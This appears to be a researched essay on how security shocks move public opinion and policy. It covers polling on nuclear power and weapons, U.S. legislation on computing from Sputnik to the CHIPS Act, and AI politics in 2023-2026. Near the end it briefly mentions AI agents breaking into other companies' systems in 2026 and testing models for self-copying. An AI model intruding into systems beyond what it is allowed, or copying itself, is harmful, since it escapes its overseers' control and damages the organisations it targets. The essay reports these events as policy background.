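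The French survey also asked respondents the question again after they had read one case for running the country entirely on renewables and another for combining them with nuclear power. In 2020 the arguments produced no net change, but in 2021 the option that included nuclear power gained eight points. In 2022 it gained five, from a higher starting point. Arguments for nuclear power had therefore begun to persuade people before the invasion. Brugidou is a researcher at EDF, which runs France's reactors, but this result gives the least support to the idea that a crisis proved EDF right.

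A longer series comes from Századvég, a Hungarian foundation that runs surveys for the Hungarian government. In the European Union, the share of people who wanted nuclear power to supply much of their country's energy rose from 17 percent in 2016 to 37 percent in 2026, and the share who wanted none fell from 45 percent to 15. Even in Austria, the share of opponents fell from 78 percent to 43. Századvég says the trend began before the energy crisis and the war. The size of the change is uncertain because the 2016 figures come from the European Social Survey, while the 2026 figures come from the foundation's own telephone interviews with 30,000 people between November 2025 and January 2026. Both sets exclude people who gave no opinion.

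These surveys show that opinion moved, and experiments can help explain why. *Towards Nuclear Fusion* (Butorac, Lalli and Nicoli, 2026) describes a conjoint experiment in which people in six countries, including Poland and Germany, compared pairs of invented plans for nuclear plants, with the features of each plan varied at random. The price of electricity mattered most by a wide margin, and people clearly preferred fuel from their own country or the EU. These results make it plausible that the war changed opinion through energy bills and dependence on Russia, and that support could weaken if new reactors made electricity more expensive.

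### Asking the same people about nuclear weapons

For *Hawks in the making* (2023), Onderco, Smetana and Etienne surveyed the same Europeans in September 2020 and June 2022, whereas the polls above interviewed different people each time. By the second survey, respondents had become much more hawkish about nuclear weapons. They thought better of nuclear deterrence, were more willing to support using the weapons, and were less keen on withdrawing American ones from Europe.

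Onderco's chapter *German Public Opinion on Nuclear Weapons* adds German interviews from May 2023. The share of Germans who thought that the American weapons in their country deterred nuclear attacks on NATO rose from 42 percent in 2020, before the invasion, to 62 percent in 2023. For non-nuclear attacks, it rose from 45 percent to 64. Germans' moral objections to nuclear weapons changed much less. Onderco described four ways of using the weapons in a war with Russia over the Baltic states, from an explosion over an empty area to a strike on Kaliningrad, and approval rose by no more than six points for any of them. Most Germans also still opposed a German bomb.

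Surveying the same people again rules out the possibility that the later sample simply contained more hawks. Onderco notes that the survey still can't isolate the effect of the war, since 21 months passed between the first two rounds. In that time, for example, Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump as president, which may have made Germans more comfortable with American weapons regardless of what Russia did.

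Comparisons between different polls are much less reliable, because the wording alone could move the answer by 50 points. In 2019, with no war in between, a Greenpeace survey found that 84 percent of Germans wanted nuclear weapons to vanish from Germany, and another survey found that only 31 percent wanted to "abandon nuclear protection". This makes it hard to tell how much opinion changed between 2016, when 85 percent of Germans in a survey for an anti-nuclear doctors' group wanted the American weapons withdrawn, and June 2022, when a broadcaster's poll found that 52 percent wanted to keep them or add to them.

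Horovitz and Onderco predicted in *How Germans Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb* (2023) that the German shift would be short-lived. Support for withdrawing the weapons had already recovered somewhat by 2023, and they expected politicians and the press to return to other subjects. The 2023 interviews only partly support this prediction, because belief in deterrence had not fallen back.

### Interviews on either side of an event

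CBOS was interviewing Poles from 7 to 17 November 2022, and on the 15th a missile fell on the Polish village of Przewodów and killed two people. CBOS checked whether this had frightened Poles, and found that 75 percent thought the war in Ukraine threatened their country's security, compared with 76 percent in October. However, most respondents had probably answered before the missile fell.

A better method is the unexpected-event survey design, which compares people interviewed just before a sudden event with people interviewed just after it in the same survey. If the interview dates are unrelated to the event, the two groups should differ only by chance and by the event's effect on them.

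Klymak and Vlandas (2023), in *The Impact of Russia's Invasion on European Attitudes*, used this design. Interviewers for the European Social Survey were at work in eight countries on 24 February 2022: Greece, Italy, Montenegro, the Netherlands, North Macedonia, Norway, Portugal and Switzerland. Klymak and Vlandas estimated

y = α + β·Invasion + γ·X + country effect + error

where y is a person's answer to a question, Invasion is 1 for people interviewed after the invasion began and 0 for everyone else, and X stands for characteristics such as age and education. The number that matters is β, the average difference that the invasion made.

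Comparing people interviewed before and after an event shows its effect only under certain conditions. The later group must have heard of the event, which they almost certainly had here. The event must not have changed who was interviewed. Klymak and Vlandas argue that the survey set its dates in advance, but the two groups still differed somewhat, so they reweighted the earlier group to match the later one. Nothing else that happened around the same time must have caused the difference in opinion. To address this, they repeated the analysis for eight windows, ranging from seven to 60 days after the invasion. A shorter window leaves less time for other events but includes fewer people.

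After the invasion, people attached more importance to living in a democracy, were less willing to accept a leader above the law, and became more favorable to European unification. EU citizens were less likely to want to leave the union, but only for the first 14 days, and more positive views of what immigrants contribute faded after about a month.

These results deserve some caution. Klymak and Vlandas tested 17 attitudes over eight windows, which makes 136 estimates. Their charts use 90 percent confidence intervals, so about 14 estimates would look significant by chance even if the invasion had changed nothing. Russia had also been massing troops for months, so people interviewed in early February were already living through part of the crisis.

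The design can show whether an event changed opinion at once, but it is weaker evidence of whether the change lasted. The survey interviewed each person only once, and the longer the window around the event, the more of the difference between people interviewed before and after it may come from prices, refugees or elections. Parties usually take months to reverse a position, so a two-week effect on voters may be over before any party has to decide. The European Social Survey study also had no question on nuclear power. To measure the invasion's effect on Polish opinion about reactors this way, CBOS would have needed to be asking about them on the day Russia invaded.

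### What people say about AI and China

Pollsters studying AI have mostly asked people to imagine a trade-off with China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered American voters from 3–7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that might give China the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents, but more Republicans wanted it than did not. A March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters found a similar result, with majorities in both parties.

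A majority in the March 2025 survey also wanted to keep the American lead in AI and slow China down. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) found that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at six or more on a scale from zero to ten, and 37 percent gave it a ten. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but they were no more worried about China leading.

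Both findings can be true, since most people would like both safety and the lead. When respondents had to choose in April 2026, most chose safety. But the question described losing the lead as a possibility, and a security shock would make people feel it had already happened. Polls taken before a shock may not predict opinion after it. In May 2021, 64 percent of Poles opposed a nuclear plant near their home, and 18 months later only 34 percent did.

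*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, about six military uses of AI that differed in how lethal they were and how much control humans kept. People who thought AI was beneficial were much more supportive of these uses, as expected. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, which the researchers had not expected. One possible explanation is that people who think AI is dangerous would rather their own army had it than only the enemy's. If so, a rival's breakthrough could turn some of the public's fear of AI into support for building it faster. The survey found only a correlation, however, and did not test this explanation.

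### Experiments on AI messages

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 experiment that varied only what Americans read about China. Participants first read that experts thought an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. One argued for investing heavily to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. One of these quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking, who appealed to common humanity.

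Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race. The article about staying ahead of China and the Hawking article had little effect on either answer. The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. Since the Hawking article gave nearly the same warning with little effect, the Musk result could be partly due to chance.

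The null result for the nationalist article is also less reassuring for the AI safety coalition because everyone in the study, including the comparison group, had already read about the arms race. The experiment shows that one more article made little difference, but it can't show the effect of hearing about the race at all. Many respondents also did not see cooperation and military investment as alternatives, and 29 percent of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment.

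A much smaller experiment came closer to simulating a security shock. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* surveyed 42 members of a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a major topic. They estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China, and about half of them first imagined being president and hearing that China had made an AI breakthrough. The title suggests that the scenario raised the estimates, but the evidence is weak. With about 21 people in each group, and answers that typically vary by 25 points, a difference of less than about 15 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. The experiment also measured the volunteers' predictions of what governments would do, rather than their own policy preferences.

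*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a larger conjoint experiment in seven countries that varied the features of AI rules. On a separate question, support for regulation in general was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and did not depend on political ideology when the countries were pooled. This is good evidence about what people want in ordinary times, but the experiment did not vary the threat, so it can't show whether a crisis would change their preferences.

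There is also some evidence on shocks that reveal a danger. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) ran focus groups on warnings about AI. In the first round, participants dismissed talk of catastrophic risks as scaremongering. Before the second round, the full extent of an AI incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became public. The researchers replaced the script's quotations from Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic with an account of the incident. Participants found the new script much more persuasive, and many were horrified.

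Focus groups are small, and the researchers both removed the famous names from the script and added the incident, so either change could have helped. But most participants had not heard of the incident until the researchers told them about it, so the event by itself had not changed their minds.

### Whether politicians lead opinion or follow it

In several of these cases, governments acted before opinion visibly changed. Poland announced plans for six large reactors in September 2021, four months after CBOS found more opponents than supporters. In Germany, several parties called for the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons in their 2021 manifestos, in line with public opinion. According to *Permissive dissensus*, the new government nevertheless quickly committed to keeping them, and soon after the invasion decided to buy F-35 aircraft that could carry them. Horovitz and Onderco think such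 decisions helped change public opinion. They add that the war brought experts on deterrence into the media and pushed out advocates of disarmament, which fits Berinsky's finding that citizens respond to what leaders say about events.

The evidence from Germany after Fukushima points partly the other way, since Merkel risked losing voters who had turned against nuclear power within days. Brugidou and Bouillet take a middle position. Drawing on the political scientist John Zaller, they argue that politicians try both to shape opinion and to guess what voters will want once a crisis is over. This seems accurate but is hard to test, because the polls can look the same whether a politician persuaded voters or guessed correctly what they would want.

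American leaders and voters currently disagree about AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of a race with China largely to technology executives. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, for example, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Swartz lists Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks among those who have argued that regulation could make the country lose its lead. Voters seem to agree that the lead matters, but not that it justifies weaker rules. A March 2026 poll described by Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, is consistent with this, although the artists' campaign that paid for it wants stricter rules.

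More Republican voters want regulation than oppose it, so Republican leaders who oppose it are not following their own voters. Karol found much the same on same-sex marriage.

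## Laws passed and bills dropped on computing, 1957–2022

Polls can't show whether frightened voters get the laws they ask for, but Congress recorded many of its votes on computing and the research behind it. The Soviet satellite Sputnik and the attacks of September 11, 2001 were sudden shocks. Competition with Japan in the 1980s and with China after about 2015 built up over years, so neither was a security shock in the sense used here, although supporters of new spending often talked as if it were. When opponents of federal spending gave way in these episodes, they usually did so for something labeled as defense, and they kept most of their general objections.

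### Sputnik and federal aid to schools

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. People still use the name for a sign that a rival has pulled ahead, as some did in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model. Sputnik's clearest effect in Congress was on an old argument about schools.

Since the 1940s the Senate had passed many bills to give public schools federal money, but all had died in the House. Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, explained why in the Senate Historical Office interview *The National Defense Education Act* (1983). The US Chamber of Commerce fought the bills with what he called "Reds, race, and religion". Business groups warned of federal control over what teachers taught. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from New York, would propose denying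 money to schools that discriminated, and the bill would collapse. Protestants and Catholics quarreled over whether church schools should get a share.

Soon after the launch, McClure wrote to his chairman, Lister Hill of Alabama, that Sputnik was the opportunity they had been waiting for. Carl Elliott, another Alabama Democrat, ran the House subcommittee on education and had the same idea. According to WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*, Elliott was traveling the country to hold hearings on school aid when the news came, and an aide remembered him saying that they had better get home quickly. McClure invented the title "National Defense Education Act". He thought it was awful but chose it because he could not see how anyone would attack it. When opponents warned of socialism, he recalled, the committee had "Edward Teller and the Hydrogen Bomb to clobber them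 with".

McClure, Hill and Elliott had wanted federal aid for years and used the Sputnik scare to get some, much as Sabatier's framework would predict. The Eisenhower administration had also supported money for school construction before Sputnik, and it offered its own bill, which McClure says was very similar to Hill's. The change was in the House, which voted 259 to 110 on 19 August 1958 to send the bill to a conference with the Senate (Voteview's *85th Congress > House > Vote 183*). That was a procedural vote, so it is only a rough measure of support for the law.

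Three members of the House Committee on Education and Labor still objected. Their minority views, printed in the committee's *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (1958), make a stronger case than one might expect. The head of the National Merit Scholarships had testified that about 97 percent of the 7,500 strongest students in his program were already in college, so federal scholarships would mostly replace private ones. The three members added that engineering enrollment had grown by more than 70 percent in six years without a new law, and that schools wanting to teach more science could spend less on square dancing and beauty care. They also printed a business executive's testimony that the administration had just agreed to return vocational education to the states, and was now proposing similar federal programs because of an emergency he considered imaginary. His doubt was reasonable,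 since one satellite is weak evidence about the quality of American schools.

The final law was also much smaller than advocates of school aid had wanted. Krettek's *A Report from Washington* put its cost at $887 million over four years. The Senate rejected an amendment to add grants for school construction, which the president's side voted against. The House committee's bill had included about 23,000 new scholarships a year, but members denounced them as socialism, and the conference settled on loans that students had to repay. McClure thought Elliott had planned this defeat, letting opponents kill the scholarships so that the other titles would pass almost unread.

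McClure overstated the 1958 law's effect in saying that it ended both parties' opposition to federal aid for education. In August 1961 the House refused, by 170 votes to 242, to consider a bill that combined school construction money with an extension of the 1958 loans (Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 84*). McClure blamed older members' dislike of President Kennedy, which may be part of the reason, but the dispute over church schools was also unresolved. Broad aid to schools passed only in 1965, under Lyndon Johnson, when its designers tied the money to poor children instead of to school systems.

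The defense label also caused trouble. At the end of the drafting, a Republican aide suggested requiring professors who received money to swear a loyalty oath. Hill accepted the requirement, expecting to remove it later, but the House embraced it. Harvard, Yale and other universities protested loudly. Kennedy, then a senator, rushed a repeal bill to the floor. The Senate sent it back to committee, but a later version became law.

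### ARPA and the money for computers

On 7 February 1958 the defense secretary, Neil McElroy, responded to Sputnik by signing a directive that created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which later added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA. The Defense Department did not have to reverse its position to do this. The agency's first projects were space technology, missile defense and solid rocket fuel, according to its own short history, *ARPA Is Born*.

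ARPA took up computing in 1962, when it set up the Information Processing Techniques Office, partly because Kennedy had asked for better ways to command and control the armed forces. The office's first director, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, cared more about people and computers working together, and his superiors were too busy with missiles to interfere. By 1965 the office was spending $15 million a year and had more influence on computer science than any other government agency, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

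Sputnik did contribute to modern computing, but its effect depended on a new president and a director with his own ideas. The government was already paying for roughly three-quarters of American computing in the 1950s, mainly because of the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the Korean War. In 1951, for example, the Navy planned to cut its spending on MIT's Whirlwind computer from $1.15 million a year to $250,000, but the Air Force rescued the machine because it wanted a system to track Soviet bombers. Critics of federal research had been fairly quiet during that decade. Sputnik made them louder, but they complained that the government was organizing research badly, and very few wanted it to do less. Sputnik brought computing more money and a better agency, but no party reversed its position.

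### Strategic Computing and its critics

Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 promising to shrink the government's role in the economy and enlarge its armed forces. Both promises applied to computing. Japan's trade ministry had begun a "Fifth Generation" program to build machines for artificial intelligence, and American firms feared losing the chip and computer markets to Japan as they had been losing the car market.

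In 1983 DARPA asked Congress for about $600 million for a Strategic Computing Initiative. Robert Kahn, who designed it, argued that national security depended on a strong domestic computer industry. But DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), had the words "Critical Problems in Defense" in its title, and it promised the Army a vehicle that could drive itself across rough country, the Air Force a cockpit assistant that took spoken commands from the pilot, and the Navy a program that advised commanders in battle.

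This is a weak case of reversal. Conservatives who disliked subsidies had rarely objected to military research, and DARPA's spending on advanced chip design had already risen from less than $15 million in 1979 to more than $93 million in 1982. Japan became an argument for enlarging a budget that was growing without it. War on the Rocks attributes the program to the Cold War build-up and general optimism about computers, and judges that it promised too much and delivered too little.

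Some computer scientists saw a danger in the plan. In 1981 a few researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto started an electronic discussion of nuclear war, which by 1983 had grown into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). One founder, Severo Ornstein, had helped build the ARPANET, which led to the internet. Like the atomic scientists, CPSR's members were criticizing the use of technology they had helped to make, much of it with military funding.

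CPSR's main objection was technical. DARPA's planners expected that a defense against nuclear missiles would have to react so fast that it would rely almost completely on automated systems. Ornstein and two other members, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, answered in 1984 that every computer system can behave wrongly in situations its designers did not foresee. A nuclear crisis would be full of such situations, and nobody could rehearse one properly. They concluded that people should not hand over decisions with such terrible consequences to computers, however clever the software became. This argument did not depend on which country was ahead, so Japanese or Soviet progress gave CPSR's members no reason to drop it.

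They did not stop the program. Congress funded it, universities took the money, and it wound down over the following decade, mostly because the technology fell short of expectations. CPSR may have done more through its Washington office, which turned to privacy and encryption. That work led to the founding of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in 1994, which played a central part in the 2001 fight over encryption.

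### SEMATECH

A subsidy for ordinary commercial manufacturing was the harder test of Reagan's principles. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies were selling more memory chips than American companies, which accused them of selling below cost. Japan's government had organized joint research among its chipmakers in the late 1970s, and American companies wanted something similar.

The Reagan administration at first opposed this government partnership with an industry as improper industrial policy, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Tunnel at the End of the Light*. Industrial policy means favoring particular industries with public money, and free-market conservatives object that officials are bad at choosing them.

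In 1987, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recast the loss of chip manufacturing as a military problem. The task force wrote that its plan would certainly help commercial firms, but called this "an unfortunate basis" for refusing to spend defense money on it. It also argued that single companies could no longer compete with foreign alliances of firms, universities and governments. That March, the task force's chairman, Norman Augustine, testified at a Senate hearing on the same day as Robert Noyce, a founder of Intel who spoke for the chip industry.

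Congress approved SEMATECH, a consortium that fourteen chipmakers joined. The companies were to pay half of its budget of about $200 million a year, and federal, state and local governments were to pay the rest. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) reports that the Defense Department contributed $100 million in fiscal 1988 and about the same the next year.

The people who ran SEMATECH didn't always make the defense argument for it. In May 1988, a SEMATECH representative named Kane told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that the work was "not defense oriented" but "a commercial enterprise", although he added that national defense needed a healthy chip industry. His two statements are compatible, but almost any large industry is essential to defense in that sense, which is why the defense label was so useful.

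The administration only partly reversed its position. It accepted the money, and George H. W. Bush's government put another $100 million in its budget for 1991, but neither president gave up the principle. *DRAM Scam* (1992), an attack on SEMATECH in the free-market magazine *Reason*, observed that both administrations had generally opposed anything resembling industrial policy, but that the White House had recently found a way to support money for commercial technology. Largely because of Bush's science adviser, Allan Bromley, it now did so if the research was "generic" enough to count as "precompetitive", meaning that it came before the stage at which firms compete with products, which let officials say that they were not picking winners.

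Unusually, the subsidy ended. In 1994 SEMATECH's board decided to take no federal money after fiscal 1996, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy* (2025). American chipmakers had recovered by then and no longer needed the federal government enough to tolerate it as a partner.

### Online privacy after September 11

In May 2000 the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), asked Congress for a law on online privacy. Its survey had found that only about a fifth of commercial websites followed all four of its basic privacy principles, and three of the five commissioners concluded that the industry could not regulate itself. On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington, the new chairman, Timothy Muris, withdrew the request, saying it was "too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation"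 (eWeek, *FTCs Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation*, 2001).

The evidence suggests that the attacks did not drive the FTC's own decision, although the writer Shoshana Zuboff has argued that they turned Washington from regulating internet companies to relying on their data. President Bush had made Muris chairman in June, and an announcement by the FTC (2001) describes the October speech as the result of four months of meetings with staff, companies and consumer groups. His stated reasons were cost and practicality. Banks had just mailed their customers millions of privacy notices under a 1999 law, and Muris complained that "acres of trees died" to produce notices that hardly anyone could understand (Chief Marketer's *FTC Chairman Calls for Moderate Privacy Agenda* (2001)). He called security issues a matter for others and raised the FTC's spending on privacy by 50 percent.

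Muris could have had reasons he didn't mention, and people who want to drop a policy in a crisis seldom say that the crisis is convenient. But a Republican chairman who was skeptical of new regulation would probably have made the same choice without the September 11 attacks. The commission's position changed because its chairman changed, and the people who had wanted a law still wanted one. Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked* reports that fellow commissioners and privacy groups criticized the decision at once. One speech on the commission's list for 2002, "Online Privacy Legislation Can Help Restore Consumer Confidence After Sept. 11", used the attacks as an argument for privacy law.

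The attacks may have mattered more in Congress, which could have passed a privacy law without the FTC's support. It spent that October on the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers to tap phones, follow internet traffic and demand business records. The House passed the final version on 24 October by 357 votes to 66. Republicans voted 211 to three in favor and Democrats 145 to 62. The Senate passed it the next day by 98 to one, with Russ Feingold of Wisconsin casting the only vote against.

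Those totals don't show that some members changed position. Bob Barr, a Georgia Republican, had led the House's resistance to wider wiretapping powers in the 1990s. He voted for the Patriot Act and later campaigned against it. Uneasy members had insisted that many of the act's surveillance powers expire at the end of 2005, which on paper made them temporary. But in 2006 Congress renewed most of them and made most of those permanent. The best-known power, over business records, lasted until 2020, though Congress had cut it back by then. The time limits were a weaker commitment than Germany's refusal to buy new reactor fuel in 2022, because officials could keep using the surveillance powers at no extra cost, which made renewal easy.

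### The encryption bill that never came

Two days after the September 11 attacks, Senator Judd Gregg, a New Hampshire Republican, called on the Senate floor for a worldwide ban on encryption products that governments could not open. Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. According to Fisher's *Escrow* (2001), the proposal would have required users to deposit copies of their keys with the government or a trusted third party. Police could then have read terrorists' messages and, in principle, those of every other user.

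On 16 October 2001, Senator Gregg's spokesman said he had "no intention" of introducing an anti-encryption bill, McCullagh (2001) reported in *Sen. Gregg changes his mind, won't introduce anti-encryption bill*. Conditions had seemed ideal for one: the country was frightened, the White House wanted new surveillance powers, and Congress was about to grant them almost unanimously. But the coalition against Gregg had not lost any important members.

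Opponents of government access to encrypted messages already had an alliance and a set of arguments in September 2001. The Clinton administration had spent most of the 1990s trying to secure such access, and had sent an ambassador abroad to win over other governments, before giving up. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had fought that campaign alongside software companies and some conservative Republicans.

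Its members also argued that weakening encryption would harm security. Representative Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, said the choice was "not a matter of privacy vs. security, but security vs. security", in an article that the site HITB reposted. He argued that encryption protected power plants, the stock exchange and government communications, and that a deliberate weakness in it would help an attacker. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made the same case in *Efforts to Limit Encryption Are Bad for Security* (2001), adding that limits would do little to stop terrorists. Lawmakers who feared another attack could accept these arguments, whereas opponents of the Patriot Act mostly had to ask frightened people to put liberty first.

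Companies stood to lose money too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote to Gregg on 4 October to object, and when he backed down it noted that he had done so "in the wake of" its letter (CCIA (2001)). The letter probably had less influence than that suggests. According to a note reposted by the German group FITUG, Gregg's office said on 18 September, more than two weeks before the letter, that he had no plans for a bill. But he spoke in favour of the idea again the next day, so his office may only have been cautious.

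The biggest difference between Gregg's idea and the Patriot Act may have been the administration's support. The Justice Department drafted much of the Patriot Act and pressed for it daily, while one critic of Gregg's idea said there was no sign that the administration was serious about it. Gregg was one senator without a bill, which made him much easier to oppose than a president with one. The encryption coalition held, but the White House never seriously tested it that autumn.

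### The CHIPS and Science Act

Rivalry with China revived the arguments for SEMATECH on a far larger scale. By 2020 Taiwan, which China claims, made most of the world's advanced chips. In June 2020 two senators, John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed subsidies for American chip plants. The pandemic chip shortage later became severe, and car factories stopped because they could not get cheap components.

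The final law, which Joe Biden signed in August 2022, offered about $54 billion for chip manufacturing and research, and a tax credit worth 25 percent of a company's investment in chipmaking. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* notes that many observers cited SEMATECH as a precedent for the law's research center. SEMATECH was much smaller, and $54 billion would have covered its federal funding for more than 500 years, without adjusting for inflation.

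| Vote | Result | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, June 2021 (broader bill) | 68–32 | 19 |
| House, February 2022 (its own version) | 222–210 | 1 |
| Senate, July 2022 (final) | 64–33 | 17 |
| House, July 2022 (final) | 243–187 | 24 |

About a third of Republicans supported the subsidies in the final Senate vote, and about one in nine did in the House, where every vote against the bill was Republican. The rivalry with China had clearly moved some members away from the old rule against subsidies, but most still held to it, or at least voted that way.

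Some of the Senate's loudest critics of Beijing voted against the bill. Marco Rubio, Tom Cotton, Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley were among the Republicans who voted no, according to a Democratic statement published by WisPolitics. Rubio complained that the bill did too little to stop American technology from reaching China. Other opponents called it "corporate welfare", according to Good Morning America. They shared Cornyn's view of the threat but disagreed with him about what the country lacked.

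Party tactics also explain some of the votes. Republicans walked out of talks on the wider bill in early July because Democrats were preparing a separate climate and tax law, and supporters had to rush to save the chip money (AIP, 2022). Just after the Senate passed the chip bill, Democrats announced a deal on the climate and tax law. House Republican leaders then pressed their members to oppose the chip bill, and 24 defied them by voting for it (Michigan Public, 2022). Some Republicans who voted no might have voted yes without this dispute, so the count may understate how many accepted the subsidies in principle.

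Republicans' actions in power support that suspicion. In March 2025 Donald Trump called the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing" and asked Congress to get rid of it. Four months later Congress raised the chip tax credit from 25 to 35 percent in a large budget law that passed with only Republican votes. Many of those Republicans had voted against the CHIPS Act, though probably few backed the new law for the chip credit alone. In August the government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel and paid for most of it with CHIPS Act grants. Reagan's officials had funded SEMATECH and kept opposing industrial policy, but they never bought shares in a chipmaker.

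## Observing AI politics under security pressure, 2023–2026

Pollsters have mostly asked about hypothetical AI crises, but American politicians have had to respond to several real ones since January 2025. None came close to a war over AI, so they are a mild test of how the AI safety coalition and its opponents behave under pressure. The table lists these crises in date order.

| Date | Event | Kind of event | Main response on AI policy |
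|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | China's DeepSeek releases its R1 model | A rival's advance | People who already wanted faster development cited it |
| Early 2026 | The war on Iran | A war | No clear change |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model that excels at finding software flaws | A danger from a model | The White House began reviewing models before release |
| Summer 2026 | AI agents break into other companies' systems | A danger from models | A voluntary accord, then a House caucus |
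| December 2026 | AI models find weaknesses in cryptography | A danger from models | Too early to tell |

Only DeepSeek's model and the war on Iran are clearly security shocks in the sense used here, because those dangers came from other states. Mythos is closer to Fukushima, although officials worried less about an accident than about hackers using such a model. Most earlier cases began with a party that opposed a technology, but the Trump administration wanted faster AI development from the start, so a reversal would mean moving towards restraint.

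### From safety summits to the race with China

In 2023 the governments of most rich democracies talked about advanced AI largely as a risk to manage. The G7 countries wrote a code of conduct that asked developers to test their models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves. Britain hosted a summit on AI safety, and Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test models. South Korea hosted a second summit in 2024.

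*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how quickly the tone changed. France called the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit, and it produced investment pledges worth more than 100 billion. Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That June, the G7 issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety".

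American AI policy changed mainly through replacement, when a new president took office. Most of the change came before DeepSeek's R1 model set off record losses in the shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Trump had campaigned on repealing President Biden's executive order on AI, which asked developers to evaluate their models for safety, and he did so on his first day in office, a week before Nvidia's shares fell. In autumn 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had already proposed a program like the Manhattan Project to win the race for advanced AI. As with Sputnik, people who already had a plan used a rival's success to argue for it.

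France reversed its position earlier and more clearly. In 2022 it proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. About 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. Emmanuel Macron was president throughout, so this was a conversion, and no sudden event explains it. Kraus points to Mistral, a French AI company founded in 2023. Cédric O, a co-founder and Macron's former minister for digital affairs, warned that the cost of complying with the Act could kill the company. In Karol's terms, a group close to the government had acquired a new interest. Fear of falling behind foreign companies was part of the argument, but France had been building up its technology industry since Macron's election in 2017.

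The testing institutes changed their names, but their work changed less. Britain's institute said it would no longer study bias or freedom of speech, but it kept testing models for dangerous abilities. CAISI, which many people expected to turn from safety to promoting AI, went on evaluating models, including DeepSeek's, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The American position on international rules had hardened, however. At the next summit, in India in February 2026, the US delegation spoke of "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

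### The defeat of the 2025 moratorium

In the first half of 2025, House Republicans added a clause to Trump's large budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, the clause received little attention until the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she had voted for the bill without knowing about the clause and would otherwise have voted no.

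The opposition included the left-wing senators Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders, labor unions, conservative Christians and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Seventeen Republican governors signed a letter against the clause. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, its main defender, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to cut the ban to five years, but the deal collapsed after Bannon and others complained to her office. Blackburn then co-sponsored an amendment to remove the ban, which the Senate adopted 99 to 1.

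The 99–1 vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. Republican leaders had needed the votes of almost all their members, and several had already rebelled, including Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. Once supporters of the ban saw that it would fail, they had little reason to vote for it.

No new shock prompted the Republican revolt, but it came less than six months after DeepSeek's success, when the argument that state laws would slow American companies in their rivalry with China should have been at its most persuasive. That argument did not hold the party together. Most of the rebels were concerned with child safety and the rights of states rather than a catastrophe, and some objected on religious grounds to building a machine that might surpass people. A threat from China would not address any of those objections, so this part of the opposition may be fairly resistant to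 a security shock.

Some politicians moved the other way. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, signed one of the country's main state AI laws in 2024 but supported a federal moratorium on such laws a year later. In August 2025, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others in the industry pledged $200 million to two super PACs, campaign groups that can spend without limit, to oppose candidates who favored restrictions.

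### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

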